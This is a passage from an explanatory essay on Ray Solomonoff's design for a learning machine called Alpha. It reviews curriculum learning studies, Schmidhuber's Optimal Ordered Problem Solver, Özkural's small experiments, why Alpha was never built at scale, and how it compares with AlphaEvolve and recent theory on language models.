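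The network without a curriculum still learned almost as well. A curriculum can make gradient descent faster or steadier, but Alpha needs its training sequence to make the search possible. Without it, Alpha would face a jump of 116 days in the example above, and for a solution twice as long the jump would exceed the age of the universe. Gradient descent can use an answer that is slightly wrong, because the error determines how to adjust the network's weights. Simple Levin search only checks whether a candidate succeeds, so a program with twelve of its thirteen symbols right doesn't help it find the last one.

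Recent experiments with language models also find modest effects. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They ranked texts by measures such as readability and variety of vocabulary. The better curricula needed 18 to 45% fewer steps to match training in random order, although the highest figures are for reaching 99.5% of the random-order models' best score. With strict ordering, most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training, but it lasted when the curriculum served as a warm-up before random training, with gains of up to 3.5%. To check whether the curriculum merely selected better texts, they took the texts that some models had seen before reaching their best scores, shuffled them, and trained new models on them. The new models did better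 than the random baseline but worse than the models trained in order, so both selection and order contributed.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters for longer, on 300 billion tokens, and used the same texts in every order. Curricula made training steadier in the smaller models, but the difference was smaller at 410 million parameters. The models went through the same phases of learning in every order analyzed. Reversing one of the curricula removed much of its gain in accuracy. However, sorting the texts also changed when the models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, which may explain part of the gains.

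Reinforcement learning is closer to Alpha, because the model tries to solve problems and is rewarded mainly for correct answers. Results on training order conflict. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-to-hard training beat random order, hard-to-easy training did worst, and a curriculum that adapted to the model did best. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), easy-to-hard training gave better results on hard problems and hard-to-easy training gave better results on easy ones, but a uniform mixture did better than either overall.

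Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, used problems more like Solomonoff's, because the harder ones combine the steps of the easier ones. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, then tested them on harder problems of the same kinds. Every order had the same number of training updates. They found no consistent advantage for any curriculum, with either reinforcement learning or training on worked solutions. For example, after a one-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic problems of one to five steps, its accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5% to 60% with random order and to 63% with easy-to-hard order. They caution that order might still affect the speed of learning, or matter for larger models.

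Conceptual jump size may explain this result. Before the training began, the same model could solve 39% of the five-step problems, the hardest of that kind in its training set. On a second kind of arithmetic problem, it could solve 4% of the hardest. Even 4% means about one correct answer in 25 attempts, whereas the untrained machine in the earlier example has one chance in ten trillion of generating its 13-symbol solution. The model's earlier training on ordinary text had already made correct answers likely enough to find, as Alpha's first lessons are meant to do, so a better order could save little.

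## What was built, and why Alpha was never built at scale

No one has built Alpha as Solomonoff described it. Two small systems come closest. Jürgen Schmidhuber published one in July 2002, five months before Solomonoff presented his design in Whistler, so it is related to Alpha but does not implement it. Özkural built the other from Solomonoff's descriptions, with some advice from him.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

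Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) combined Levin search with a memory for earlier solutions. The system, OOPS, builds a program one instruction at a time and runs it as it grows. When the program needs another instruction, the system tries the possible ones in turn. It gives up on a program once the running time exceeds the program's probability multiplied by the total search time so far. When a program solves a task, the system stores it in a memory that later programs can read but not change.

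A later program can call a frozen one, or copy it and edit the copy. It can also raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the frozen program, so the rest of the later program is more likely to contain them.

For each new task, OOPS divides its time equally between two searches. The first covers only extensions of the latest solution and tests them on the new task alone, since that solution already handles the earlier ones. The second starts from scratch and looks for a single program that solves every task so far. If the latest solution also works for all future tasks, the system wastes at most half its time looking for a replacement.

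Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive program can generate these moves. It shifts the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then shifts the n − 1 disks on top of it. OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer.

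He first gave it an easier task. Given a number n, it had to write n ones followed by n twos. For n up to 5, the system kept patching its old code with extra instructions. At n = 6, it found a new five-instruction program that called itself and worked for every n up to 30. This took about 0.3 days. OOPS then started on the puzzle, and by about the third day it had found a program for three disks. That program was general and solved every case up to 30 disks. The whole run took about four days. Earlier learning systems had managed three to five disks, and planning programs tended to fail above 15.

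The successful program has ten instructions. The first three compute the number 2 and raise the probabilities of the instructions in frozen program number 2, the solver for ones and twos. That program's instructions include those for defining a procedure and making it call itself, which the remaining seven instructions use to build the recursion. The old program contributed a preference for the instructions that recursion requires, but the new program never calls it.

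This is good evidence that solving an easy problem can help a system solve a hard one, but it comes from a single pair of problems, each posed in 30 sizes for a total of 60 tasks. Schmidhuber also reports that he helped the system. He made the task-specific instructions easy to reach, raised the probability of the boosting instruction, and adjusted other probabilities by hand when the system moved from one problem to the other. He chose the preparatory task because he hoped it would teach the system about recursion. OOPS cannot invent such tasks, and he warns that a badly chosen sequence may take longer to solve than the final task alone.

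### Özkural's experiments

Özkural's *Gigamachine* (2017) describes a desktop version of his Scheme system. Despite its date, the paper seems to report an earlier stage than his 2011 work, since he had programmed only two of his four update methods and still planned a parallel version. The system learned to square and add numbers and to compute a few logical functions. The share of its candidate programs that produced errors fell during training, from 97% at one stage of the search for squaring to 88% at the same stage of the search for the factorial function, the last problem. The system did not learn the factorial function, and Özkural stopped the search after it had spent more than a day on the fifth example, 4! = 24.

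The 2011 version used all four update methods and ran on 144 processor cores. Özkural gave it six functions to learn, each from two to four examples, and ran the sequence once with updates and once without.

| Function | Seconds without updates | Seconds with updates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 16.3 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Sum of two numbers | 20.0 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Test for zero | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
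| Fourth power | 1,760 | 6.5 | 272 |
| NAND (true unless both inputs are true) | 3,497 | 209.5 | 17 |
| XOR (true if exactly one input is true) | 1,849 | 4.2 | 438 |
| Whole sequence | 7,150 | 245.1 | 29 |

The fourth power problem is the clearest example of how the system learned, because its solution defines the squaring function found earlier and applies it twice. Learning helped even more with XOR, probably because its program resembles the one for NAND, which the system had just found. The memory that made this learning possible grew by only 1,293 bytes.

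These are very small tests. A programmer could write any of the six functions in a minute. NAND and XOR have only four possible inputs each, so the four examples covered every case and left the system nothing to generalize. On a shorter sequence of three easier problems, updates reduced the total time from 17 seconds to 10. Neither Özkural nor Schmidhuber reports running the same problems in a different order, so their experiments are evidence for reusing solutions more than for any particular order of problems.

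Solomonoff would probably not have minded that the experiment was small, because he had told Özkural that showing learning across a sequence of simple problems was more important than solving a difficult one. By that standard the experiment succeeded. But Özkural expected a future system to learn from millions of small problems. In *Gigamachine* he also doubted that his program could find what Phase 2 requires without a huge training sequence that led very closely up to it.

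In 2011 Özkural still planned to build Phase 2, but in 2018 he proposed a successor, Omega. Its design included eight languages for representing solutions, six classes of neural networks and a large stock of ready-made statistical methods. He wrote that its core "surely cannot be Levin search", and suggested evolutionary search over network designs as one alternative. He reported that two of the eight languages were working but gave no experimental results, and he does not appear to have published any since. He wrote that whether Omega's initial methods were enough for problems on a human scale remained "to be demonstrated empirically".

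### Was the design adequate?

At the end of his last paper, Solomonoff listed his methods for designing training sequences, updating the guiding probability distribution and measuring learning. He called these three methods "adequate for designing a true AGI", meaning a machine with general intelligence. If such a machine failed to learn, he wrote, either the jumps in its training sequence were too large or its update method could not recognize useful functions and the conditions for using them.

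That diagnosis makes the claim hard to test, because almost any disappointing experiment can be blamed on a sequence or an update that needed more work. In one sense the claim is also too easy to satisfy, because Levin search will eventually find any program that solves a problem and passes its test. The claim is interesting only if it means that people could build the machine with realistic amounts of time and computing, and that version of the claim faces three obstacles.

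One obstacle to building Alpha at scale is search time, which doubles with each additional bit of the solution. In Özkural's experiments without updates, the NAND program had a probability of about 2⁻³², and 144 cores took 58 minutes to find it. At the same speed, and with the same running time per test, a solution ten bits longer would take about 41 days, and one 20 bits longer about 116 years. Updates shorten the search only to the extent that the new solution resembles old ones. With updates on, NAND still took up 85% of the total time, because it was the first logical function in the sequence. Gács and Vitányi also cite search time in judging that Levin's algorithm does not seem practical in its present form.

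Solomonoff's answer was to keep the jumps small, which requires an update that finds useful subfunctions and learns where they apply. He had methods of updating, but none that did this fast enough. Besides prediction by partial matching and genetic programming, his last paper considers echo state machines and support vector regression. Echo state machines, a kind of neural network, run very fast, while support vector regression predicts very well but is slow. Neither handles recursive functions. He wrote in the same paper that "much work needs to be done" on recognizing subfunctions and their contexts, which is the best evidence against his claim.

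The third obstacle is the labor of writing problems. Gács and Vitányi recall that Solomonoff spent many years working out examples, mostly about the language of arithmetic expressions. They add that a programmer could have put the rules of arithmetic into the machine directly. The machine needs a teacher for knowledge that no one can write down directly, and they knew of no theory that distinguishes this knowledge from the kind someone can write down. A trainer would also find it hardest to break solutions into small steps when teaching this knowledge.

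The method for measuring learning worked best. When Özkural turned updates on, the conceptual jump size of the fourth power fell by a factor of 2,097 and the actual search time by a factor of 272. The measure overstated the gain but correctly indicated that it was large.

### One man and a small company

Solomonoff worked largely alone. His employer depended on military money and foundered after the US government ended defense funding of civil research in 1968. In 1970 he founded Oxbridge Research, a one-member company. Gács and Vitányi remark that it is unusual for a major scientist to have no regular employment at all. Grace Solomonoff writes that for most of his life he had no academic or industrial support, though she also mentions technology grants to the company and visiting posts in Saarbrücken, Lugano and London. In the 1990s he started a business to predict share prices with his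 theories, but gave it up because "convergence was not fast enough".

In his last paper, Solomonoff hoped that several research groups would build systems like his that were similar enough to merge. He meant to present the paper in person, according to the Conference on Artificial General Intelligence's notice *Ray Solomonoff, 1926-2009*, but he died three months before the meeting and left no team to continue the work.

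The obituary and the biography document these facts but don't give them as the reason Alpha was never built at scale. Still, it is reasonable to infer that they contributed, since one person in his eighties could hardly write long training sequences and also invent a faster update. A well-funded group would have made progress on both, but it would have faced the same exponential search. Özkural had the use of a national computing center, and his system still learned only six small functions. The technical obstacles therefore seem to explain more than the lack of money does.

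Neural networks trained by gradient descent may also have drawn researchers away from program search, but this too is an inference, and the evidence for it is thin. Özkural named the success of deep learning as one of the two most important developments since 2002, and he included many neural networks in Omega, but he is one researcher. Most of that success also came after Solomonoff's death, so it cannot account for the years from 2002 to 2009. Solomonoff himself would have been hard to persuade, since Gács and Vitányi report that he considered the usual approach to speech recognition misguided, with its algorithms of as many as 2,000 adjustable numbers.

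### Alpha and present systems

Some of what large language models do looks like what Solomonoff wanted. Achille and Soatto, two researchers at Amazon, take his idea that experience should shorten the search for solutions and apply it to these models. They write that the idea remained mostly academic for decades because it seemed to require learning a probability distribution over programs for a given task. In their view, large models can now "effectively encode distributions over programs".

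A language model often works on a problem by writing out intermediate steps, one piece of text at a time. Achille and Soatto treat this as a path through a series of states. They multiply the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the path, much as Alpha multiplies the probabilities of the choices that build a program. This lets them apply Levin's and Solomonoff's results to language models, including their theorem on how much shared information can speed up a search. For example, eleven shared bits allow a speed-up of about 2,000 times, roughly the drop that Özkural measured in the jump size of the fourth power.

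The theorem sets an upper limit, and a trained model may fall well short of it. It also applies only where some procedure can check or score an answer. For such problems, Achille and Soatto prove that a solver can reach the best possible results by brute force and learn nothing from its past if its time is not penalized. Solomonoff had warned about this informally. They conclude that a model's accuracy can be a misleading measure of its intelligence unless one also counts the time it takes.

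AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, allows a closer comparison because it searches for programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system with two main parts. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, runs and scores each new program. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives more detail. The model's prompt contains a description of the task and one or more earlier programs with their scores. The model reasons about them and proposes replacements for particular passages of code. The system stores the new program and its score in a database, which it draws on for later prompts. AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical constructions, and researchers have used it to prove limits on how well any efficient algorithm can approximate certain problems, including a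 version of the traveling salesman problem.

Like Alpha, AlphaEvolve generates programs, tests them and reuses parts of earlier attempts, but this similarity does not mean it was derived from Alpha. Its designers drew on evolutionary computation and language models, which have long histories of their own, and Achille and Soatto made their connection to Solomonoff in retrospect.

Alpha would learn by compressing a record of its own solutions, while AlphaEvolve's language model acquires most of its skill beforehand, by gradient descent on vast amounts of text. The probability the model gives to the next symbol of a program depends on both the problem and the part of the program already written. Solomonoff wanted this property but could not get it at a usable speed. The model does not change while AlphaEvolve works on a problem, and the system stores what it learns during the search in its database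 of programs.

Much of the text is explanation, worked examples and finished code that people wrote for one another, and no one arranged it as a course for a machine, with steps of 10 or 20 bits. A model trained on thousands of sorting programs does not have to discover sorting through small searches. Alpha would have had to discover each such function by solving a problem, or be given it through what Solomonoff called "brain surgery".

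AlphaEvolve's search relies less on probabilities than Alpha's does. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it writes, and so, implicitly, to programs. But many different chains of reasoning and editing can produce the same program, and no one adds up their probabilities. AlphaEvolve therefore can't give each candidate running time in proportion to its probability, as Levin search does, and a user can't calculate a conceptual jump size in advance. AlphaEvolve also has no guarantee that a search will end within about 2t/p. However, the evaluator's scores let it improve on programs that nearly succeed.

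People still have to prepare the problems. An AlphaEvolve user writes a statement of the goal and a simple initial program, and usually the evaluator too. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. Solomonoff expected trainers to spend their time finding easier problems that lead up to a hard one, whereas AlphaEvolve's users spend much of their time working out how to state the hard problem itself.
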